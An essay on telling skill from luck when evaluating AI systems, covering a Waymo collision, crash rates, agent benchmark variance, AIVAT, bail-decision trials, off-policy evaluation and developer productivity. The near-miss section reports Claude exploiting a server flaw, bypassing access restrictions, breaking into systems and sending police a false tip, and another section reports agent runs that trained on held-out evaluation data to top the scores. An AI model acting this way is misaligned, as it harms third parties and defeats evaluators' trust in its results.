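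The route is harder to judge. A car on another street would have missed this girl but might have encountered other children. Avoiding the school was the better decision only if the other streets looked safer beforehand, and knowing about the collision makes them look safer than they did. A reviewer also has to ask whether slowing from 17 to 13 mph looked right given what the taxi could detect at the time, because it looks obviously right once a child has run out.

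NHTSA's question about caution is of this kind. To answer it, investigators need to know what the taxi had detected, how its software handles streets next to a school zone, and how often children run out in such places. They can answer it without knowing whether a human would have hit the girl at 14 mph. In the Axios article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, asked Waymo to release the video, which would help because it might show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

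### Replaying other people's crashes

Waymo had used simulated replacements on a larger scale before. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed how the vehicles had moved in 72 of the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software.

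In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It prevented 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% were largely unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind.

The perfect score in the first group supports Koopman's point. Those crashes disappeared because the software drove normally and never created the emergency; reaction speed played no part. Scanlon and colleagues themselves stress the importance of not entering a conflict.

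The researchers also acknowledge the method's limits. Police records leave the original movements uncertain, yet each simulation uses one version of events and produces one result. They did not model how that result would vary if the reconstruction were slightly wrong or the software performed differently. They also compared the software with the people who had crashed, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted, so they suggested using an attentive human as a future baseline.

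In 2022, Kusano and colleagues cited earlier tests of NIEON in reconstructed fatal crashes to support using it as a benchmark. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares NIEON with Waymo's software in 16 reconstructed conflicts that someone else had started. The software prevented 12 of the collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, against 84% for NIEON, and did better on that measure in every case. A lead of two collisions in 16 is small, but the consistent result for injuries is more persuasive, provided the reconstructions are sound.

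Even 16 cases are a better basis for judging the software than one, because errors in individual reconstructions may partly cancel out. A mistake in NIEON's reaction time, however, would affect every case in the same direction. Kusano and colleagues likewise require Waymo's software to match or beat NIEON across groups of scenarios, because they consider it impractical to require this in every variation. Waymo's post about Santa Monica applied the model to a single event, so no other cases could offset an error in the reconstruction.

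### What the crash rate adds

Real crash rates can be compared without simulating a human driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that American insurers fund. They found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

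The main difficulty was that companies must report even trivial contacts involving automated cars to the federal government, while human drivers' minor bumps often go unrecorded. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the incidents involving highly automated cars, with or without a safety driver, met or possibly met that standard. They compared the driverless Waymo incidents in this group with human crashes in state police databases, using mileage from the Federal Highway Administration and from Waymo.

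This procedure could err in either direction. The companies write the descriptions, and a bland one could make a crash look too minor to report. But people don't report every crash they should, so the human rate is probably too low, which would make Waymo's true advantage larger. Matching areas and years also doesn't guarantee that the cars drove on the same streets at the same hours. These problems could change the 68%, but they would have to be very large to erase it.

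Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The reduction was larger for the crashes that depended more on the car's own driving, which is some evidence of a real difference in driving.

The girl's parents still can't learn from the 68% figure whether a human driver would have avoided hitting her. As in the perfect medical trial, the totals would be the same whether human drivers would also have had all of the Waymo cars' crashes or none of them.

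The overall rate could also hide a problem near schools. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over a certain distance, one of them beside a school at drop-off time, and Waymo's cars would have 32 over the same distance. Two of those 32 could be beside a school at drop-off time, twice the human rate, even though Waymo's total is much lower.

The Santa Monica collision cannot overturn the 68% figure either. Even if the investigators conclude that a careful human would have driven at 13 mph and stopped, Waymo's cars will still have had fewer crashes per mile in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. But the finding would matter because every car in the fleet may share the same fault, as with the Cruise software that made a taxi pull over with a pedestrian underneath it. NHTSA estimates that 3,067 vehicles used the version of the system involved in Santa Monica. If that version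 drives too fast on streets beside schools, Waymo should correct it in all of them, however good their average record is.

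## How many results does it take to tell skill from luck?

Luck averages out over enough results, so a crash rate is better evidence about Waymo's driving than a single collision. But telling skill from luck often takes far more results than people collect, especially when the outcomes that matter most are rare.

### Comparing two success rates

Suppose one AI agent completes 60% of its tasks and another completes 50%, and a company tries each on 20 tasks. If all the results are independent, the worse agent finishes ahead about 21% of the time and ties about 10% of the time, so the company would fail to identify the better agent in almost a third of such trials.

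To plan a more reliable test, statisticians first choose two error rates. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two agents that are equally good. At 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they are looking for. Each agent then needs roughly this many tasks:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

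Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. For success rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives 385 and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so the company needs about 390 tasks for each agent.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,600 tasks per agent, and telling 51% from 50% takes about 39,000. Large differences take far fewer, so the freight shop could tell Alder's 90% from Birch's 60% with about 30 bookings each.

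### Clean records and rare disasters

When the success rate is near 50%, a test produces plenty of failures to count. A safety test may produce none, so the tester has to estimate how high the true failure rate could still be.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. An agent that completes 100 independent tasks without a failure could still plausibly fail 3% of the time.

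Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have needed 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

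Fleets have since grown enough to make such distances realistic. Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would leave an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in RAND's calculation. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo also keeps updating its software, so the older miles are good evidence about today's cars only if the updates didn't make the cars more dangerous.

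A clean record is especially misleading when the rare failure is very expensive. Take a policy that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01

The policy gains 1 in a trial without a loss, but on average it loses slightly more than 1 per trial. It still has a 60% chance of getting through 50 trials without a loss and showing a profit of 50. A manager who then compared it with a safe policy that gains 0.5 every time would see 50 against 25 and choose the policy that loses money on average.

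| Trials | Chance that the bad policy still has a clean record | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The policy would break even at one failure in 201 trials, or about 0.5% of the time. So the manager needs about 600 trials without a failure before the record alone is good evidence that such a policy is worth using. The manager must also know that a failure would lose 200, which can't be learned from a record without failures.

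### Identical runs with different results

AI agents can produce different results on the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems, for 60,000 attempts in all. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs, and many published improvements are no larger than that.

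Part of the variation comes from language models choosing words at random from a range of likely ones. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero turns this off, but the scores still varied because the hardware and software that run a model introduce tiny differences in its calculations. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

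Newer agents can be just as inconsistent. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times under identical settings. It solved 47 at least once and 14 all three times.

A company usually wants to know how an agent will do on its own task, so it can't average results over many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested agents on one such task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent software and language model 52 times each. They scored each finished program on a million flights that no agent had seen, measuring the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one. For the median combination, scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of all six combinations lay within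 0.0095 of each other.

When three runs of one combination were compared with three of another, the weaker combination came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that reliably detecting the differences they saw would take about 39 to 113 runs of each combination.

In ten of the 312 runs, the finished program broke the rules on using data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so anyone who picked the top-scoring program would have picked one that broke the rules.

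When the researchers rejected the rule-breaking programs and kept the best of three attempts, they usually got a better program than from a single attempt. A company that needs only one good program can therefore stop after a few attempts, without learning which agent is better.

Run-to-run variation is sometimes small. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants on 258 tasks involving photos, documents and screenshots. When they repeated the whole test three times, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. The weakest model succeeded 11.6% of the time and the strongest 48.8%, so rerunning the test would still have shown a large gap between them.

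An average can be steady even when the individual results are not. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding model's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five runs. Yet on 16 of the 32 test items, the same model passed in some runs and failed in others. The lucky and unlucky results mostly cancelled out in the overall score, but a customer who needs one of those 16 jobs done could still get either result.

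Small variation between reruns also doesn't show which of two closely scored models is better. The two best models in Ma and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.8% and 48.1%, a difference of two tasks out of 258. A different selection of tasks could easily have reversed their order. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce it.

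### Ten thousand copies of one model

Developers can collect thousands of results quickly by running many copies of a model at once, but the copies tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. If one copy misreads a badly drafted contract, most of the others probably will too, so a thousand misreadings provide little more evidence than one.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials. Let r be the correlation between the results of any two runs, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same:

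effective trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 10,000 runs have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, they are equivalent to about 99 independent runs. Adding runs averages out only the luck they don't share, so the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Here that limit is 100, even with a million more runs.

If the failures of the policy that fails 1% of the time are independent, a clean record over 10,000 trials is practically impossible. Suppose instead that it fails only when a certain website is down, which happens one day in a hundred, and that every copy fails on those days. A developer who runs 10,000 copies on one randomly chosen day then has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The same 10,000 runs spread over a few years would almost certainly reveal the problem.

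Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.01. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, mostly ran AI systems 64 times on each question and calculated how much of the variation in results came from differences between questions. This share is also the correlation between two runs on the same question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across two OpenAI models and three difficulty levels. By the formula above, 64 runs on one question give only about as much information about how well the model answers such questions in general as 3.2 independent trials if the correlation is 0.30, or 1.3 if it is 0.77.

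A company that only wants to know how often a model answers that one question correctly can count all 64 runs as independent, provided nothing else they share affects the result. The correlation between runs matters when the company draws conclusions about other questions, days or customers.

Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend adding more tasks before repeating any of them when the number of runs is limited. In their example, where tasks differ greatly in difficulty, dividing 400 runs among 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

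### Taking known luck out of a score

Long contests between people and machines can also leave it unclear whether skill or luck decided the result. In 2015, a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that professionals consider that margin huge, but that it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

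Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand in a million hands of the same game between computer players. With that much variation, the standard error over 80,000 hands is roughly 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Claudico's loss was about two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Trading contests are likely to be even less conclusive. Suppose an AI trader beats the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, but luck gives its yearly result a standard deviation of 20 points. It would finish ahead of the market in about 60% of years and in only 52% of two-week contests. A test with the usual error rates would need about 126 years of results. Entering a thousand copies in the same contest would help very little, because they would all be trading in the same market.

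Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, a method for getting more information from each hand of poker by correcting the score for chance events whose odds the researchers know.

Suppose the AI is about to receive a card that is equally likely to be good or bad. The researchers have estimated in advance that its position will be worth 8 chips after a good card and −8 after a bad one, so the average before the deal is 0. When the hand is over, they take the AI's actual winnings, add the average value before the deal, and subtract the value after the card it received:

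Good card, AI wins 11 chips: 11 + 0 − 8 = 3

Bad card, AI loses 6 chips: −6 + 0 − (−8) = 2

The actual results differ by 17 chips and the corrected ones by 1. The correction is −8 half the time and +8 the other half, so it averages zero and favours nobody in the long run. This is true even if the estimates are poor. If the researchers had valued the cards at 2 and −2, the corrected results would be 9 and −4, which still contain a lot of luck but have the same average. Burch and colleagues proved that the correction also averages zero in the full method, so a player cannot raise its expected score by exploiting it.

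AIVAT treats the AI's random choices the same way. A good poker player has to be unpredictable, so the AI might bluff 30% of the time in a certain position. Whether it bluffs in a particular hand is then luck. Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can add the average value of the AI's options and subtract the value of the one it took.

The method also uses the rule that opponents can't see the AI's private cards. If the AI had held different cards and made the same bets, its opponent would have acted the same way. The researchers can therefore calculate part of the missing counterfactual, which is what the AI would have won with every other hand it might have held. They average the results, weighting each by how likely the AI was to hold that hand and bet as it did.

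In tests where a computer player faced itself, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10, so researchers need about a tenth as many hands to reach the same confidence. With the same reduction, Claudico's loss would have been more than six standard errors instead of two. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the tests of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus among the method's landmark uses.

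AIVAT works because poker has exact odds. Nobody knows the odds of tomorrow's share prices, so AIVAT cannot correct a trader's score in the same way. If the freight shop used it on Alder's late delivery, the correction would replace the £500 loss with the expected £850, but the shop could have calculated that figure without waiting for the truck. The method is most useful in games and simulations where the odds of each chance event are known but the full consequences of a strategy are too complicated to calculate.

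### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck, didn't. Most records of results count it as a success, and correcting a score for luck doesn't help if the score leaves out the danger.

People tend to count near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission that failed, succeeded, or escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In other experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. A near miss can be a good reason for confidence if a safeguard prevented the harm, since it shows that the safeguard works, but if only luck prevented it, the next case may end in harm.

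Near misses are valuable evidence because they are more common than disasters. Suppose the policy that fails in 1% of trials gets into a dangerous situation in 10% of them, and nine in ten of these situations end harmlessly. The policy still has a 60% chance of a clean record over 50 trials, but more than 99% of those clean records would contain at least one near miss that a manager could treat as a warning. The manager would still have to estimate how often dangerous situations end badly, which is difficult before any of them has.

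Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions of this kind on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a local police department, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It said that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Officers who believed the tip could have wasted time or questioned an innocent person, so the small impact is weak evidence that sending it was a small mistake.

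Anthropic judged these cases by Claude's behaviour as well as its impact. It considered the behaviour less severe than in earlier incidents where Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It responded to the behaviour by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

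Waiting for visible harm would not have uncovered the earlier break-ins either. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that none of the organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July had noticed before it contacted them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did), but the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged for signs of internet access, so the scan could still have missed an incident that left no such signs.

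## How can AI decisions be compared when the alternatives were never tried?

Searching millions of transcripts can reveal more of what an AI system did, but it can't show what would have happened if the system had chosen differently. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Collecting more refusals doesn't help, because each one is missing the same information.

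### Outcomes that the decision hides

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is a recorded outcome used to train or score an algorithm, and here the decision determines which cases get one. The standard example is a defendant who can't pay bail and waits for trial in jail, so nobody finds out whether they would have come back to court.

*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) gives figures from a sample of 200,000 cases. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those missed a court date. Of the 31% who had to post bail, fewer than half got out. About 17% of all defendants therefore stayed in jail, and how many of them would have missed court is unknown. Overall, 13% of defendants failed to appear. Had the judges released everyone, that rate could have been anywhere from 13% to 30%, even assuming that bail had no effect on whether the people who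 posted it came to court.

Testing an algorithm only on defendants whose outcomes are known can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 600 of them, and the police rearrest 60, or 10%. An algorithm that uses only these records predicts a 10% risk for all 1,000 and recommends releasing them all. Its prediction exactly matches the rearrest rate among the 600 released defendants, but the other 400 have no outcomes to check it against.

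But the judge also saw these people in court, and may have jailed the other 400 because of something that isn't in the records, such as a threat against a witness. If half of them would have committed a new crime, following the algorithm would lead to 260 rearrests instead of the predicted 100. The data would look the same if the judge's hunches were worthless, in which case the algorithm is right and 360 people went to jail needlessly.

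*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring judges' private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes, but every method for doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

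The missing outcomes are also one-sided. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made very small loans. He could check whether a borrower repaid when the algorithm would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but not when it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, because no loan was made. Evaluators can therefore use past data to test an algorithm where it is stricter than people, but not where it is more lenient. The lender also notices the defaults, while a mistaken refusal harms an applicant who drops out of the data.

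A partial solution is to compare the AI with the most lenient human decision-maker. If cases are assigned to judges roughly at random and one judge releases 90% of defendants, outcomes are missing for only 10% of that judge's cases.

### An unknown that cancels

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to measure the effect of AI advice without filling in any missing outcomes. A judge decides every case, and an algorithm produces a recommendation for each one, but the judge sees the recommendation in only a randomly chosen half.

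A judge can make two kinds of error. One is to release someone whom the police then rearrest, which shows up in the data. The other is to demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which doesn't. Suppose the results for 1,000 cases in each group look like this:

| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not rearrested | 560 | 590 |
| Released, rearrested | 140 | 130 |
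| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Let S be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows S, but it is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error, because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without advice.

Each of these S people got either release or cash bail. Subtracting the ones whom the judge released leaves the ones who got cash bail needlessly:

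Advice withheld: S − 560

Advice shown: S − 590

Adding the people who were rearrested after release gives the total number of errors:

Advice withheld: (S − 560) + 140 = S − 420

Advice shown: (S − 590) + 130 = S − 460

When we subtract one total from the other, S cancels. The advice prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases, so it lowered the error rate by 4 percentage points.

We still don't know either error rate. S must be at least 590, because that many people in the second group stayed out of trouble after release, and at most 860, because 140 people in the first group got into trouble. So the judge's error rate is between 17% and 44% without advice and between 13% and 40% with it. Although these ranges mostly overlap, the error rate is exactly 4 points lower with advice for any value of S.

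The two kinds of error need not count equally. If a court considers needless cash bail ℓ times as bad as a release that ends in a rearrest, then:

change in loss = change in (released, rearrested) − ℓ × change in (released, not rearrested)

In the example, the change is −10 − 30ℓ, so the advice helps whatever the value of ℓ. If the advice had instead made the judge stricter, with 10 fewer rearrests but 30 fewer safe releases, the change would be −10 + 30ℓ. The advice would then help only if the court thought needless bail was less than a third as bad as a rearrest.

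An intermediate equation in the published paper's derivation has its sign reversed. The preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) has the correct sign, and the final theorem is correct in both versions.

### The trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple scoring system based on age and criminal history. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial, so the researchers present the results as an illustration, not as the trial's final findings.

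The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% after seeing it. When they differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. In the cases where the judge didn't see it, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose release 21% of the time, while the reverse happened 9% of the time.

The advice did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either type of error. If it only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18, so it could have had only a small effect on these rates.

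A county might also want to know how the PSA would perform without a judge. The PSA never decided a case on its own, but data from the trial provide most of the answer. If the judge released a defendant, the outcome of release is known, whatever the PSA recommended. If the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA also recommended it, both were right or both were wrong. The only uncertain cases are those where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended release.

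In each of those cases, either the PSA or the judge was right and the other was wrong, but we don't know which. Each case therefore adds one error to the PSA's total or one to the judge's, and the difference between the totals varies by two depending on who was wrong. These cases made up 9.4% of those without advice, so they alone would leave a range about 19 percentage points wide for the difference in error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both halves of the trial and using information about the defendants.

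They found that the PSA alone would impose substantially more needless cash bail than the judge. They found no statistically significant overall difference between the two in the share of defendants who would be released and then arrested for a new crime. Which system is better therefore depends on ℓ, the weight given to needless bail relative to a release followed by a new crime. Across the values tested, from 0.01 to 100, the judge was clearly better when ℓ was at least 1.78, and neither was clearly better below that.

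Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same information that the PSA uses. It is now an old model, and its input was only a short list of facts about each person, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model could do with a full case file.

### What the cancellation depends on

Randomly assigning the advice makes S equal in the two groups, but the method works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant that a computer had rated them dangerous, the defendant might behave differently after release, and S would no longer be equal. The advice in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases.

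Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt the second assumption. The trial had a single judge, who saw the PSA's recommendation only in even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so the judge might have ignored the scores, or learned from them and applied those lessons to the odd-numbered cases. Either response would make the two groups more alike, and the trial would understate the advice's potential effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the analysis to first arrests partly to make such spillover less likely.

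The objection matters even if the estimate is correct for this trial. A judge who sees a recommendation in every case may come to rely on recommendations more than one who sees them in half of cases. Experimenters can test for this by varying the proportion of cases with recommendations from judge to judge, but that requires many judges.

The definition of an error is also narrow, because it depends only on what would happen after release. If a defendant would commit a new crime with or without cash bail, imposing bail counts as correct even though it wouldn't prevent the crime. Taking both outcomes into account would require stronger assumptions, because each defendant's outcome can be observed under only one decision. For the same reason, even a perfect medical trial can't show how many patients a treatment harmed.

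### Judging a new policy by an old one's records

Often there is no trial, only a log of what an earlier policy did. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It gives more weight to recorded choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one did, and less weight to the others:

weight = probability that the new policy makes the recorded choice / probability that the old policy made it

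Suppose the freight shop's agent had sometimes booked Birch by chance, for 10% of local orders and 50% of long-distance ones. The owner wants to know how often orders would arrive on time if the agent always booked Birch. Her log contains 500 orders of each kind:

| | Birch bookings | On time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 50 | 40 (80%) | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
| Long-distance | 250 | 100 (40%) | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

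A simple average of the Birch bookings gives 140 out of 300, or 47%. That is too low because the agent mostly used Birch for difficult trips. With the weights, the estimate is (10 × 40 + 2 × 100) / 1,000 = 60%, which is what Birch would achieve on this mix of orders.

The method works only if the agent sometimes booked Birch for local orders, because no weight can supply missing results. The owner must also know the probabilities, and nothing outside the log may have influenced both the choice of carrier and the chance of delay. Bail records don't meet that last requirement if judges act on things they see in court that the records omit. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) treats bail as a problem of this kind, where the needed outcome is missing whenever the algorithm and the judge disagree.

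Longer tasks require much more data because the weights for successive choices multiply. Suppose an old policy made ten two-way choices at random, and a new policy would make one particular choice each time. The chance that a recorded run matches the new policy on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A log of 10,000 runs would contain about ten matches, each with a weight of 1,024, so a single lucky success could change the estimate by about 10 percentage points. With 20 choices, the chance of a match is less than one in a million.

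Analysts can make the estimate steadier by capping the largest weights or by using a model to predict the missing results. But capping biases the estimate, and the accuracy of the predictions depends on the model.

Logs from AI agents have the same limitations. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews evaluations of agents that can look up "skills", or reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. It is misleading to compare tasks where an agent looked up a skill with tasks where it didn't, because the agent chose which tasks went into which group. In an experiment by Cho and Park, the agent did better on tasks where it used a skill than on tasks where it didn't, but it did even better on the first group when skills were switched off. Zhang cautions that even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a skill, because whether the agent looks one up depends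 partly on chance during the run.

If an agent works in a simulated environment, developers can save its state just before a decision and run each alternative from there, many times if necessary. Courts and hospitals can't replay their decisions this way, and developers can't either once the agent has sent a real email or moved real money.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical use of off-policy evaluation concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues trained a system on hospital records to choose, every four hours, among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They estimated that its policy was better on average than the doctors' own, and found that mortality was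 lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the system would have chosen.

The patients whose treatment matched may have been less ill, so the second finding is weaker confirmation than it seems. A doctor and an algorithm will easily agree on a patient who needs hardly any medication, and such patients tend to survive.

One problem with the first finding is that the number of patients whose treatment matches the system's choices shrinks with each decision. Two days of treatment involve 12 decisions. Even if doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching the system each time, only 1 patient in 4,096 would receive matching treatment throughout, so 10,000 patients would supply two or three complete examples of its policy.

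Gottesman and colleagues raised both concerns about medical AI of this type in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). They asked whether the system has all the information that influenced the doctors, and how much of a large data set is relevant to the policy under evaluation. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019), Jeter and colleagues instead examined the treatments the AI Clinician would have given individual patients, which a specialist can assess without relying on the estimated average.

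A high off-policy estimate may therefore justify testing a treatment policy carefully, but it is not enough to justify adopting one. A trial that assigned the system's advice at random would avoid the reweighting, because some patients would receive the treatment that followed from the advice.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

A hospital can also use AI only to predict what will happen and leave the decision to doctors. Even then, judging the AI by whether its predictions come true can be misleading, because doctors may change the treatment in response to a prediction, which can affect the outcome.

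Suppose an AI divides 200 cancer patients into equal groups at high and low risk of dying within a year. At first, all of them receive intensive treatment, and 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die. The hospital then starts using the predictions. Doctors conclude that the treatment is wasted on the high-risk group and stop giving it to them. These invented figures show what could follow:

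| | Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | Deaths among 100 low-risk patients | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors use the predictions | 60 | 20 | 71% |
| High-risk patients lose the treatment | 90 | 20 | 85% |
| High-risk patients get better treatment instead | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Discrimination is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Ties count as half, and random guessing scores 50% on average.

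In the second row, the predictions lead to 30 extra deaths, and the AI's score rises from 71% to 85% because those deaths count as successful predictions. In the third row, the doctors respond to the same warning with a treatment that saves 40 lives, and the AI appears no better than a coin toss.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) call the harmful kind of model a self-fulfilling prophecy in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They prove that a model can harm a group of patients and still discriminate well after doctors start using it. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 60% of patients with a 60% predicted risk of death die. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for making decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes.

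The hospital can't tell from poor calibration after a model's introduction whether the model helped, either. In the example, the predicted 60% would be wrong whether deaths rose to 90% or fell to 20%. The hospital should compare deaths with what they would have been without the predictions, most safely by showing doctors the predictions for a randomly chosen group of patients, as in the Wisconsin trial.

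### Developers who felt faster

People who use AI in their own work can find it hard to judge whether it helps them, because a programmer who fixes a bug in an hour with AI, for example, never sees how long the fix would have taken without it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well programmers can predict AI's effect on the time their tasks take. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from their own software projects and predict how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers who used AI mostly worked with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

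The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers got the direction wrong even though they had worked both with AI allowed and without it. Outside experts got it wrong too. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

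Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general. The developers they studied had an average of five years' experience with the large projects they worked on, and the tools of early 2025 are far behind today's. The more durable finding is that the developers misjudged how fast they were working.

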